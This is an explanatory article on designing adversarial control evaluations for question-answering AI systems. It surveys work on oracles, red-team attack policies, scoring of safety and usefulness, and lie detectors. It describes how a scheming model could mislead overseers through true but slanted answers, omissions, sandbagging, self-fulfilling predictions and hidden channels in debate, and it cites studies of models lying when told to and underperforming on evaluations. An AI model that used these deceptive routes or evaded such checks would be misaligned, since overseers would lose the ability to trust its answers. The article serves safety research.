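# Running adversarial control evaluations on question-answering-only AI systems

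## Question-answering systems and the idea of a control evaluation

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI system. The evaluators assume that the system is untrustworthy, rather than testing whether it is. A red team (a group whose job is to attack) makes the model behave as if it were trying to cause harm, and the evaluators count how often the safeguards stop the harm. The method comes from AI control, a field that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still call nascent in the *International AI Safety Report*.

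A question-answering system is about the simplest kind of AI on which anyone could run a control evaluation. A person asks a question, the system returns text, and the person decides what to do about it. The system cannot delete a file or send a payment. For a long time, the main attraction of building AI this way was that it seemed to leave little to guard against.

### Oracles

The standard definition of an oracle, from *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Minds and Machines*), is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This restricts how the system can act but allows it to be arbitrarily intelligent. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were considering a superintelligence, a system far better than people at reaching its goals, and they wanted to know whether restricting it to answering questions would make it safe.

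A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains most plainly why restricting an AI to answering questions might help. It contrasts oracles with "genies", which carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own, and it calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI. Part of its argument is that an oracle has no limbs or factory, so it cannot build a way out of confinement and can affect the world only through people.

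The other part concerns how hard it is to define "safe". Suppose libertarians, communists and several religious groups each set out to build an autonomous AI they would regard as safe. Each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the results would differ wildly. If they instead set out to build a safe oracle, they would all want the same thing, a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper roughly quantifies this difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. By this measure, a safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle, because a group's whole set of values takes far longer to describe than "stay put and answer accurately".

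The paper advises against taking that estimate too literally. Another reason for caution is that people can disagree about what it means to answer "accurately". People with opposed politics can agree on what counts as an accurate answer to whether a bridge will hold, but they will agree less easily when the question is which research a ministry should fund. Answers to questions of that kind depend on the values that the argument removed.

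Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle "still remains potentially dangerous" because people ask questions in order to act on the answers. An oracle can therefore affect anything that its readers are willing to do on its word. The companion paper lists several bad outcomes: the oracle's keepers might give it more freedom than they should, engineers might build a technology from its designs without noticing a hidden defect, or an economy might come to depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. Narrowing the output, even to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", slows some of this down but does not stop an oracle from steering human affairs through the content of its answers.

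The evidence for the danger was thin, consisting mainly of an informal experiment in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and volunteers played gatekeepers, with $10 for any gatekeeper who refused to let the "AI" out. Three of the five gave in. Five games with volunteers are enough to show that this can happen, but far too few to estimate how often it would. The set-up is still recognisably a precursor of the control evaluation, since a person deliberately plays the attacker and the result depends on whether the safeguard holds. Success was also easy to judge, because it meant the gatekeeper had opened the box, whereas most later tests of question-answering systems lack such a clear outcome.

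### Research assistants that act

AI research assistants have mostly become agents rather than systems that only answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, which lets them directly affect their surroundings and the systems they connect to. It reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into 2026. Developers also use their own newest models throughout their organisations to build the next models and check the safety of existing ones.

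Evaluators' current tests reflect this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed models in 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside leading AI companies, and prompted them to carry out an entire task without human intervention, whereas an oracle only answers questions.

A developer who wants something like an oracle today therefore has to make one by restricting an existing model. An answers-only deployment uses a present-day model as an oracle. The model returns text to a person and has no tools, no accounts and no ability to act. Unlike the oracle discussed in 2012, it is an ordinary product, and the same model may well be running elsewhere as an agent.

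Bengio and colleagues distinguish a system's permissions, meaning its authorisation to take particular actions such as running code or moving money, from its access, meaning the resources and channels through which it can affect the world. Answers-only deployment removes all of the permissions and most of the access. The system can still hold personalised conversations through a chatbot, which Bengio and colleagues count as a form of access and which is the channel that worried Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom.

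The restriction leaves people with more work, since they have to run any experiments themselves. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers discuss a broader idea called "bounded autonomy", which means building systems that resemble tools or services, with well-defined tasks and fixed resources. They accept that keeping a person in the loop adds overhead, but argue that it need not sacrifice too much value, since work such as finding cures for diseases requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. The rush towards agents since then suggests that developers and their customers value autonomy more than this argument implies. Competition also favours autonomy. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may come under pressure to cut back on safeguards, including limits on access and permissions, when these are expensive or slow to put in place.

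Casper and Mindermann describe proposals for a non-agentic AI that would estimate the probability that an agent's planned action breaks a safety rule, so that a developer could block the action in time. Such a system is an oracle whose answers are probabilities. A wrong estimate could do as much harm as a bad action, which is a good reason to want a way to test the system.

### How the test works

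Control evaluations address the threat of a scheming model, one that covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, gives several examples of what such a model might do in government service. In one example, the model deliberately misrepresents facts to intelligence staff, which it could do without any tools.

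The developers begin by proposing safeguards, which here means any checks, restrictions or reviews that stand between the model's answer and the action someone takes on it. Examples include a rule that two specialists must approve every recommendation and a limit on the kinds of question that staff may ask the model.

The red team then supplies an attack policy, which is the behaviour it gives the model during the test to represent what a scheming model might do. The attack must be strong. For harm done by influencing people, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) formally requires the red team's stand-in to be at least as capable as the real model, because otherwise the test cannot give an upper limit on the risk.

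The evaluation also involves a judge and a grader, two roles that are easy to confuse. The judge is the person or model who decides whether to accept an answer without knowing the truth, and is part of what is being tested. The grader scores the test afterwards, ideally with access to the truth. In a test of medical advice, the judge might be a doctor who decides whether to follow the model's recommendation, while the grader would be someone who already knows which treatment was right for that patient.

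A control evaluation scores the safeguards on both usefulness and safety. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says the field evaluates usefulness under standard conditions and safety under the worst-case assumption that the system is misaligned. To score usefulness, testers let the model try its best and measure how useful it remains with the safeguards in place. To score safety, they switch to the attack policy and measure how much harm gets through. They judge safety by the worst attack the red team found, because a scheming model would have no reason to choose an average one.

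The safety and usefulness scores need to be read together, because a safeguard can be perfectly safe by rejecting every answer, or keep every useful answer by accepting them all. Having two specialists approve each recommendation may catch more bad advice than having one, but it takes twice as much expert time, and some questions will no longer matter by the time the second specialist gets to them. The Google DeepMind researchers recommend measuring this trade-off in a setting as close as possible to the real deployment, and looking for designs that give up less usefulness for a given level of safety.

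### Why the test can leave scheming undecided

The testers never have to establish whether the model is scheming. This is the method's main advantage, because that question has proved very hard to answer.

Good behaviour is ambiguous. The Google DeepMind researchers point out that if developers train a model against a misconduct detector until the detector finds nothing, the model may have become aligned, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the detector misses. The quality of the tests is also a problem. *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, previews a review of 445 AI evaluations across many subjects, which found that papers often fail to define their concepts and claim more than their evidence supports. The article also cites UK researchers who want more rigorous ways of studying scheming because they regard it as a serious risk.

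Apollo Research concludes that failing to find scheming does not prove there is none, so evaluators should also check whether the controls would contain the harm if scheming had gone undetected.

A little arithmetic makes the logic clear. Let *p* be the probability that the model is scheming, which nobody knows. Let *s* be the fraction of attempts in which the red team's worst attack gets past the safeguards. If the real model could do no better than the red team, then the chance that any one answer is a successful attack is at most *p* × *s*. And since *p* cannot be greater than 1, that chance is at most *s*. If the worst attack succeeds in 2 attempts out of 100, the developers can rely on the figure of 2 percent whether they think scheming is nearly certain or wildly unlikely. (The figure covers deliberate attacks only. A model can also be honestly wrong, and that needs a separate measurement.)

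The argument holds only if the red team is at least as good at attacking as the model would be and the grader can tell when an attack has succeeded. Without such a grader, nobody can calculate *s*.

### A faulty program and a bad recommendation

Suppose a bank asks a model for a program that calculates loan repayments. Under the attack policy, the model returns a program that works for nearly every loan but overcharges the customer on one type. The judge is an engineer, who reads the code, runs the usual checks and decides whether to approve it. The grader then runs the program on a hidden test, which the engineer doesn't have, and compares its output with correct repayments worked out in advance for that type of loan. The attack succeeded if the engineer approved the program and it fails the hidden test. If the engineer sent it back, the safeguard worked. Another grader would reach the same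 verdict, and after a few hundred repetitions the testers can calculate how often the attack succeeds.

Suppose a research foundation has money for one of two experiments and asks the model which to fund. Under the attack policy, the model recommends the one less likely to produce useful findings. A programme officer, acting as the judge, finds the recommendation sensible and releases the money. Two years later, the experiment produces an uninteresting result.

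It is hard to see what test the grader could run to expose this. Good experiments often produce dull results, and an honest adviser might have recommended the same one. The foundation never paid for the other experiment, so nobody knows what it would have found. The grader knows that the red team instructed the model to give bad advice, but this shows only what the model was trying to do, not whether the foundation lost anything by listening. The model may even have picked the better experiment by mistake.

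Many ordinary questions fall between these two cases. Bengio and colleagues give the example of whether a doctor should prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, high blood pressure, kidney disease and a history of falls. Warfarin protects against stroke but raises the risk of internal bleeding, and even an experienced doctor needs time and close attention to tell whether a model's answer is good.

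Researchers in AI control usually describe their work in terms of dangerous actions, which a safeguard detects and blocks or reverses. The faulty loan program fits that description fairly well, because the grader can run it and watch it go wrong. The foundation's bad advice fits much less well, which raises the question of whether the method still works when the only output is an answer.

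## What counts as a successful attack through an answer

The testers could define a successful attack on the bank in one sentence, but anyone doing the same for the research foundation would first have to decide where to look for the damage.

It helps to give the grader information that the foundation never had. Suppose the testers choose two crop experiments, a soil trial and a seed trial, that other teams have finished but not yet published. The grader knows from the results that the soil trial produced useful findings and the seed trial produced almost none. Under the attack policy, the model recommends the seed trial. A programme officer who has not seen the results acts as the judge and decides which trial to fund.

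### The answer, the belief and the outcome

The grader could count the attack as a success as soon as the model names the seed trial, because that answer is wrong. A stricter standard would also require the officer to believe the answer. The strictest would require that the foundation has spent its money on the seed trial and gone without the soil trial's findings.

These verdicts can differ. The officer may spot a weak argument and fund the soil trial anyway, so the wrong answer misleads nobody. The officer may believe the answer but discover that the year's budget has run out, so the false belief does no harm. An answer can also do harm without being believed, if an officer who distrusts the recommendation spends so long checking it that both teams miss the planting season. And an officer can form the false belief from an answer that contains no false sentence.

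American securities law makes a similar separation. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) note in *Truth and Deception* that the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that any investor relied on it. Damages at trial, however, typically depend on showing that the misstatement caused the loss, known as "loss causation".

In a control evaluation, the choice of what to grade determines which safeguards get credit. A grader who looks only at the answer gives no credit to an officer who catches the mistake. A grader who looks at the officer's belief credits the officer but not later checks, such as a required sign-off from a second specialist. Only the outcome reflects every safeguard, but it also depends on luck, since a badly chosen experiment sometimes turns up something valuable. A sensible compromise is to count the attack as successful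 when the foundation funds the experiment that the grader knows to be worse.

Belief is the hardest of the three to assess, because an attack may succeed without changing the officer's opinion. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016), a survey of definitions, describes a scheme in which deception includes causing someone to keep believing something, and in which a person can deceive by not telling. If the officer already preferred the seed trial, the model need only leave out its flaws, and a grader who measures changes of opinion will record no effect.

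Bertomeu and Cheynel's economic model shows how truth and belief can pull apart in the other direction too. A sender with private information chooses a report *r* to maximise

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ|s])²

Here P(r) is what the reader comes to believe, and the sender wants it to be high. The second term is a penalty for lying that grows with the distance between the report and *s* + *x*, which is what the sender would report by using the language literally. *s* is the sender's information, and *x* is the distortion from having to use imperfect words. The last term is a penalty for deception that grows with the distance between the reader's belief and the sender's best estimate.

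Suppose everyone knows that an adviser adds 10 points to every score. A reader who sees 70 subtracts 10 and correctly believes 60. If the adviser instead gives the true score of 60, the reader believes 50 and has been misled by a true statement. In the formal model, raising the penalty for lying reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because more of the language's distortion reaches the reader. Raising the penalty for deception has the opposite effects. A grader who rewards only literal truth could therefore leave judges worse informed. But the exaggeration is harmless only because the reader expects it, and a scheming AI hides its bias, so the officer can't correct for it.

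### Kinds of harmful answer

The table applies the three criteria to five kinds of answer, assuming in each case that the attack works.

| Kind of answer | Is the answer false? | Is the judge's belief false? | What is the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Yes | Yes | A decision based on a falsehood |
| True but misleading | No | Yes | A decision based on a distorted picture |
| Deliberately poorer than the model's best | Often not | Only about how good the advice is | The loss of the better answer |
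| Self-fulfilling prediction | Not once it has come true | Often only about what else could have happened | The loss of a better alternative |
| Harmless singly, harmful together | No | Not about any single answer | The total effect of many decisions |

A grader who scores only truth will reliably catch only false answers, such as one that invents strong yields from earlier seed trials. Existing tests also focus mainly on falsehood. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks relevant to deception by language models. All of them test for fabrication, 18 percent test for omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion, the paper's term for true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Omission and distortion are harder to test for because scoring an omission requires specifying what the model should have said, and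 scoring a distortion requires judging what a reader would infer.

### True answers that mislead

The model could mislead the officer without saying anything false. It could open with the seed trial's experienced team and low cost, then mention in its last line that the method has never worked outdoors.

Models already shift their answers this way when they have a goal. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used 160 scenarios in which a model summarises six facts, three in favour and three against, for someone facing a decision. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment, but was not told to mislead anyone. Across 12 model configurations, the summaries written for an institution still included 98.9 percent of the favourable facts and 98.5 percent of the adverse ones, barely less than the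 neutral summaries.

The order and the wording changed more. The favourable fact came before the adverse one in about 11 more of every 100 pairs, and all 12 configurations described the facts in terms that suited the goal better. A maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". These scores measure only the text, so they don't show that any reader formed a false belief. To test that, a grader could ask the officer questions that the facts settle, such as which trial is more likely to fail outdoors, and compare the replies with those of officers who read a neutral answer.

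Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge, can produce the right verdict and still leave an adviser free to shape what else the judge believes. Each adviser can point out what the other left unsaid, but usually several honest arguments would win, and an adviser can choose among them for its own reasons. In their example, an adviser correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. If the real cause was a design fault, the judge reaches the right verdict but blames the wrong people. Similarly, a debate could lead the programme officer to fund the soil trial, correctly, while leaving a false impression that the seed team is incompetent and should get nothing next year either.

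Holland and colleagues support the argument with theorems about a formal debate. In each of T rounds, a debater reports a probability, shifted up or down by a small amount Δ depending on a hidden fact that the debate is not about. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect the debater's chance of winning. But the information the transcript reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact is fully revealed.

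However, information about a hidden fact can be accurate, and a judge is not worse off for learning more about why a bridge failed. The theorems establish that a channel for such information stays open even when the verdict is correct. A debater could plausibly use that channel to plant a false belief, but the bridge example only illustrates this possibility and does not prove it.

### Answers below the model's best

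A model can also do damage by withholding information. Suppose it finds that a cheap change to the soil trial would double the number of useful findings, but it recommends the trial without mentioning the change. The reasons it gives are true, and the officer's only mistake is to assume that this is the best advice the model could give. The foundation gets half the useful findings it could have had.

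Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a model that does badly on an evaluation because it reasons that this makes its deployment more likely. Shi and colleagues classify sandbagging as a false claim about the model's own capabilities. That fits a model that pretends not to know how to design a trial, but silently leaving out an improvement involves no claim and looks more like omission.

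A grader can't detect the loss by examining the answer, because the answer is acceptable on its own. The grader has to compare it with the answer the model would have given if it had been trying, so the definition of success depends on the choice of baseline.

### Predictions that come true because someone made them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, ran a small experiment in which an oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors and customers react to a published prediction, so the company's actual profit becomes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of what the oracle predicted. Take a company that would have earned 6 if the oracle had said nothing. The oracle predicts 6, and the company earns

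0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8

The prediction would have been exactly right if nobody had read it, but people did, and it was off by 1.8.

An oracle can remove that error by predicting the number that its own influence will bring about. That number, *p*, has to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. If the oracle predicts 10.5, the company earns 10.5. A grader who compares predictions with events gives this oracle full marks and gives the one that predicted 6 a lower score, although 10.5 is 75 percent more than the company would have earned if left alone.

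Under this rule, 10.5 is the only prediction that comes true. A prediction of 20, for example, produces a profit of 16.2. A question about which project will do better can leave the model more freedom, because more than one answer may come true. Suppose the model tells the foundation that the seed trial will produce more findings than the soil trial. The foundation funds the seed trial, the soil team disbands for lack of money, and the seed trial's few findings beat the soil trial's none. If the model had named the soil trial, that prediction would have come true too. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions like this as the worst to ask an oracle whose answers people will read, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

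Such attacks are especially hard to grade. The two crop experiments are already over, so a prediction can't change their results, and the test leaves this attack out.

 For live projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project together with another that the funder picks at random, and judging the advice by how much better the recommended one does. That gives the grader something to compare, at the price of a second project. (They also propose an oracle that learns only from predictions nobody reads.)

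van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, raise the problem for medicine. If a model predicts that a patient will not survive an operation, and the surgeons therefore don't operate, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction.

Truth-based scoring can also penalise good answers. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the model warns that a flood will destroy the soil trial, and the foundation pays for a drain that saves it, the warning turns out to be false even though it helped save the trial.

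### Answers that do harm only together

Letting an oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged harmless can make it safer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this can fail when several answers combine. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers. If they put half of a larger question to each of two oracles, the combined reply has 10 bits and 1,024 possible values, which nobody has judged harmless.

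In a more ordinary version, the foundation makes 40 choices over a year, each between a soil project and an equally good seed project, and the model recommends seeds 28 times. No single recommendation is a mistake, but an adviser who picked at random would recommend seeds at least that often in fewer than 1 year in 100. A few years like this could leave the country with hardly any soil research.

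The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed, is 0 percent if a grader marks the 40 recommendations one at a time and 100 percent if the grader treats the whole year as one attack. The testers therefore have to choose the unit before they start counting. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, uses an agent's complete run at a task as its unit. That helps when the harm builds up within one run, but the foundation's 40 choices may be spread across 40 separate conversations.

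### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

So far, an attack has counted as a failure if the officer sees through it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) would still count some such attempts as harmful. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them.

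On this account, manipulation always does process harm, whether or not it works, because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. It does outcome harm only if the person changes a belief or behaviour and the change is bad for them. A model that invents a deadline to rush the officer has done process harm even if the officer dismisses the deadline.

One reason to measure the process is that developers can observe a model's behaviour before they release it. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, manipulative behaviour and its effects did not reliably go together, which weakens a second possible reason, that the behaviour predicts the effects. The European Union's AI Act, as they describe it, concerns mainly outcomes, and bans manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

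Akbulut and colleagues measure belief and behaviour separately. Participants rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model, then choose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. This records movement towards the model's goal, whether or not it is also movement away from the truth. An officer who switches from the seed trial to the soil trial after hearing a good argument has moved a long way but has not been harmed. The requirement that the change be bad for the person is also too narrow for a control evaluation, because when the foundation funds the wrong trial, the harm falls on the foundation and the farmers rather than the officer.

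Process harm is worth recording, since an attempt that fails on one officer may work on the next. But it should not count as a successful attack, because the safeguard has worked when an officer recognises a manipulative answer and rejects it.

### Whether intent belongs in the definition

Akbulut and colleagues' definition requires manipulation to be deliberate, which a reader often can't tell from the text. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could write the same sentence because it lacked accurate information and produced something plausible, because training had rewarded it for agreeing with what users seem to believe, or because it had a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves.

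Smith and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, argue that the difference matters. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect fools predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Developers can measure an unintended fault such as flattery and train it away, but a strategic deceiver might work against the measurement. To distinguish a bluff from a learned habit, as the dog's may be, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour follows the other party's beliefs. For a language model, this requires claims about its beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that there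 may be no definite answer.

This is a strong argument for trying to detect intent, but a weaker one for including intent in the definition of success. The foundation loses the same findings whether the bad advice was malicious or mistaken. The testers also know what they told the model to aim for, so they don't need to infer it from the answer. But they need to know how often the officer would have funded the seed trial on an honest model's advice, so that they don't attribute ordinary errors to the attack.

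A definition of deception that leaves out intent can still depend on the model's state of mind. *AgentDecept* counts a statement as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, and makes no claim about purpose. But it excludes honest uncertainty and cases where the model relied on corrupted data it had no reason to suspect, and it counts a withheld fact only if the model knew it. Testers can make sure the attacking model knows the relevant facts by giving it the results of both trials, so that ignorance can't explain a recommendation of the seed trial.

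Graders can still disagree about where deception begins. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft method for auditing AI systems, defines it roughly as a material claim that conflicts with the agreed reference material or goes beyond what it supports. In the paper, three models graded the same 120 conversations against the same ten criteria, and the share that passed ranged from 80 to 95 percent. Two of the graders passed nearly the same share, 80 and 82 percent, but disagreed about 26 conversations. One objected more often when the tested model yielded slightly to pressure from the user, and the other objected more often to factual errors.

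## Whether an instructed attacker can stand in for a scheming model

Suppose the testers have defined success and run the crop-trial test 200 times. The attacking model recommends the worse trial every time, and programme officers fund it 12 times, an attack success rate of 6 percent. The foundation wants to know what this implies for the model it will actually use, which nobody has told to attack but which may be scheming.

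Sampling error aside, the foundation can conclude that a scheming model would succeed at most 6 percent of the time if four premises hold:

1. The attack policy does at least as well as a scheming model would.
2. The judges in the test are as good, or as poor, as those in deployment.
3. The test questions include those on which an attack would matter.
4. The grader recognises a successful attack.

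None of these requires the attacker to want to do harm. A locksmith can find out how hard a safe is to open without wanting the money inside. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) makes a similar point about lie detectors. If a detector only has to help catch attacks, testing it on a model that carries one out may be enough, whatever that model believes. Testers need proof of the model's beliefs only if they want the detector to support claims about beliefs.

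### An attacker that is only pretending

The first premise is open to doubt because the red team's model is following an instruction. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) concede this about their own benchmark in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. The benchmark scores a method of supervision by how much better an adviser does when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. The adviser is a language model told to argue truthfully or untruthfully, so all the results assume that current models can simulate both good and bad behaviour "reasonably well".

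Some models rarely or never follow instructions to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a customer-service agent first correctly states, in reply to a neutral question, what the company owes a customer. The researchers then tell it to deny the claim and give a false explanation. Thirteen of the 18 models lied in more than 80 percent of cases, but GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. A red team that instructed GPT-5.5 this way could record an attack success rate of zero even with no safeguards in place.

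Other models accept the attacker's role but perform it badly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which human judges did better when an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies gave it away. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judges 40 percent of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that honesty training may make it harder for a model to argue for a falsehood.

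Models have improved a lot since then, but KnownLieBench gives some reason to think the problem persists. It compares lies told on instruction with lies told by models that had only a business reason to lie. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, distrustful customers caught 95 percent of the instructed lies and 72 percent of the others. Trusting customers caught 57 percent and 32 percent. The comparison is rough, because the customers were simulated and the instructions came with a deceptive role and worked examples. Still, the results count against the assumption that an instructed liar must be the more dangerous kind.

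Smith and colleagues question whether a model in this position is deceiving anyone or just acting. In one scenario they examined, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. When they asked the same model who had probably written prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

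The difference between an instructed attacker and a scheming model matters to the foundation only where it affects a safeguard. A programme officer sees only the text, so an instructed lie is as good a test as one from a scheming model if it is equally convincing. An overacted lie is easier to catch. Some proposed safeguards, however, look inside the model for signs of lying, and for these the difference is large. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so that guessing scores 50 percent. When prompts led models to lie, three detectors that used internal activity or the probabilities of possible replies had median scores of 81 to 85 percent. On models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, the scores fell to between 50 and 65 percent. If the foundation relied on such a detector and tested it only with instructed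 lies, its 6 percent figure could be far too low.

### Making the attacker stronger

Besides asking a model to pretend to scheme, the red team can give it the results of both crop trials and tell it exactly how the safeguards work and which recommendations earlier officers rejected. The red team can also train the attacker to succeed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an adviser to maximise the score it earned by arguing for its assigned answer.

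A real scheming model would probably have few of these advantages. It might not know that a second specialist reviews its recommendations, and it would have to attack without first practising on the same officers. If the red team's attacker knows more and has practised more, the measured rate is likely to be too high, which is safer than too low. An attacker that fools more officers also gives a better upper limit than one that fools fewer, even if its lies are less like a real schemer's.

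However, information can't make up for every lack of ability. Knowing that two specialists will check the recommendation doesn't help an attacker that can't write an argument good enough to convince either of them. If next year's model can write one, this year's 6 percent figure doesn't apply to it. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that they did not train their lying models directly against the detectors, and they regard doing so as an important next step.

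An attacker can also be too strong. If the red team gives it knowledge that no deployed model could have, the foundation may reject safeguards that would have been good enough, and lose the useful advice they would have let through.

### Who chooses the adviser's side

The testers must also decide how often the adviser should be wrong. The best-developed designs come from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a consultancy experiment, an adviser argues to a judge for an answer, and the designs differ in who chooses that answer.

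In the crop test, the adviser always argues for the wrong answer, so every run provides data on attacks. But an officer who notices the pattern can do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. The design also doesn't test whether the safeguards let good advice through.

In random consultancy, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used this design with people judging claims about COVID-19. Judges gain nothing by always accepting or always rejecting the advice, since either rule is right half the time. If testers report the two halves separately, the wrong half gives the attack success rate and the right half shows how much good advice the judge accepts. If they report only average accuracy, a judge who catches more attacks but also rejects more good advice may appear unchanged.

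In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by keeping only the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's own choice was correct on 88 percent of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84 percent of questions without an article and 71 percent of questions with images.

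Free choice can give a high score to a judge who provides no oversight, although it looks like the most realistic setup, since a deployed model does choose its own answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with an example they call OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the adviser says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose, it argued for the correct answer to more than 90 percent of a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge who always believed it would therefore be right more than 90 percent of the time, and would outscore a weak judge who tried to check the arguments. The same judge would never be right if the adviser always chose the wrong answer.

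The table shows how two careless judges would score when each question has two possible answers.

| How the adviser gets its side | Accuracy of a judge who accepts everything | Accuracy of a judge who rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Always the wrong one | 0% | 100% |
| The wrong one half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Free choice by a model that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% |

The 90 percent in the last row comes entirely from the adviser. Free choice therefore measures how honest and capable today's models are, and a developer could raise the score by swapping in a better model without changing the safeguards. This would not help against a scheming model, which would choose differently from today's models.

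Still, the freely chosen errors are worth studying. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against wrong answers the adviser would have chosen itself than against wrong answers in general, and they suspect this is because the questions the adviser gets wrong are harder. A scheming model could deliberately attack on hard questions, so it makes sense to let the red team's attacker decide when to attack while keeping its goal fixed.

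### Judges on their guard

The same officers could judge advice differently in the test than in deployment. In the test, they know they are in an experiment and may suspect that some of the advice is bad, while in deployment they may have had months of good advice from the same model.

In KnownLieBench, the customer's initial trust had little effect on how often models lied, but a large effect on how often the lies worked. Among the same 11 models, uninstructed lies succeeded about 18 percent of the time with distrustful customers and 58 percent with trusting ones. The researchers designed the simulated customers to check less when they trusted more, so the size of the effect may be different with real people.

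Some studies have found that people do defer to AI, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one of their two studies, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This kind of deference usually serves people well in ordinary work, but it leads to errors in random consultancy, where the adviser is wrong half the time.

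Rarity also makes detection harder. Untrained people searching images for something that appears in at most 10 percent of them can miss it at least 40 percent of the time, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That number doesn't transfer to reading funding advice, which is a different task, but *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* likewise says that attackers have the advantage when fraudulent messages are infrequent.

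Telling the officers that attacks are rare may not be enough to reproduce this. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment that separately varied how common targets were and how common participants expected them to be. Errors depended on the true frequency and not the instructions, although other research suggests that expectations also matter. The testers may therefore have to make attacks actually rare, which requires many more decisions. Observing 100 attacks takes 200 decisions if half the recommendations are attacks, but 10,000 if 1 in 100 is.

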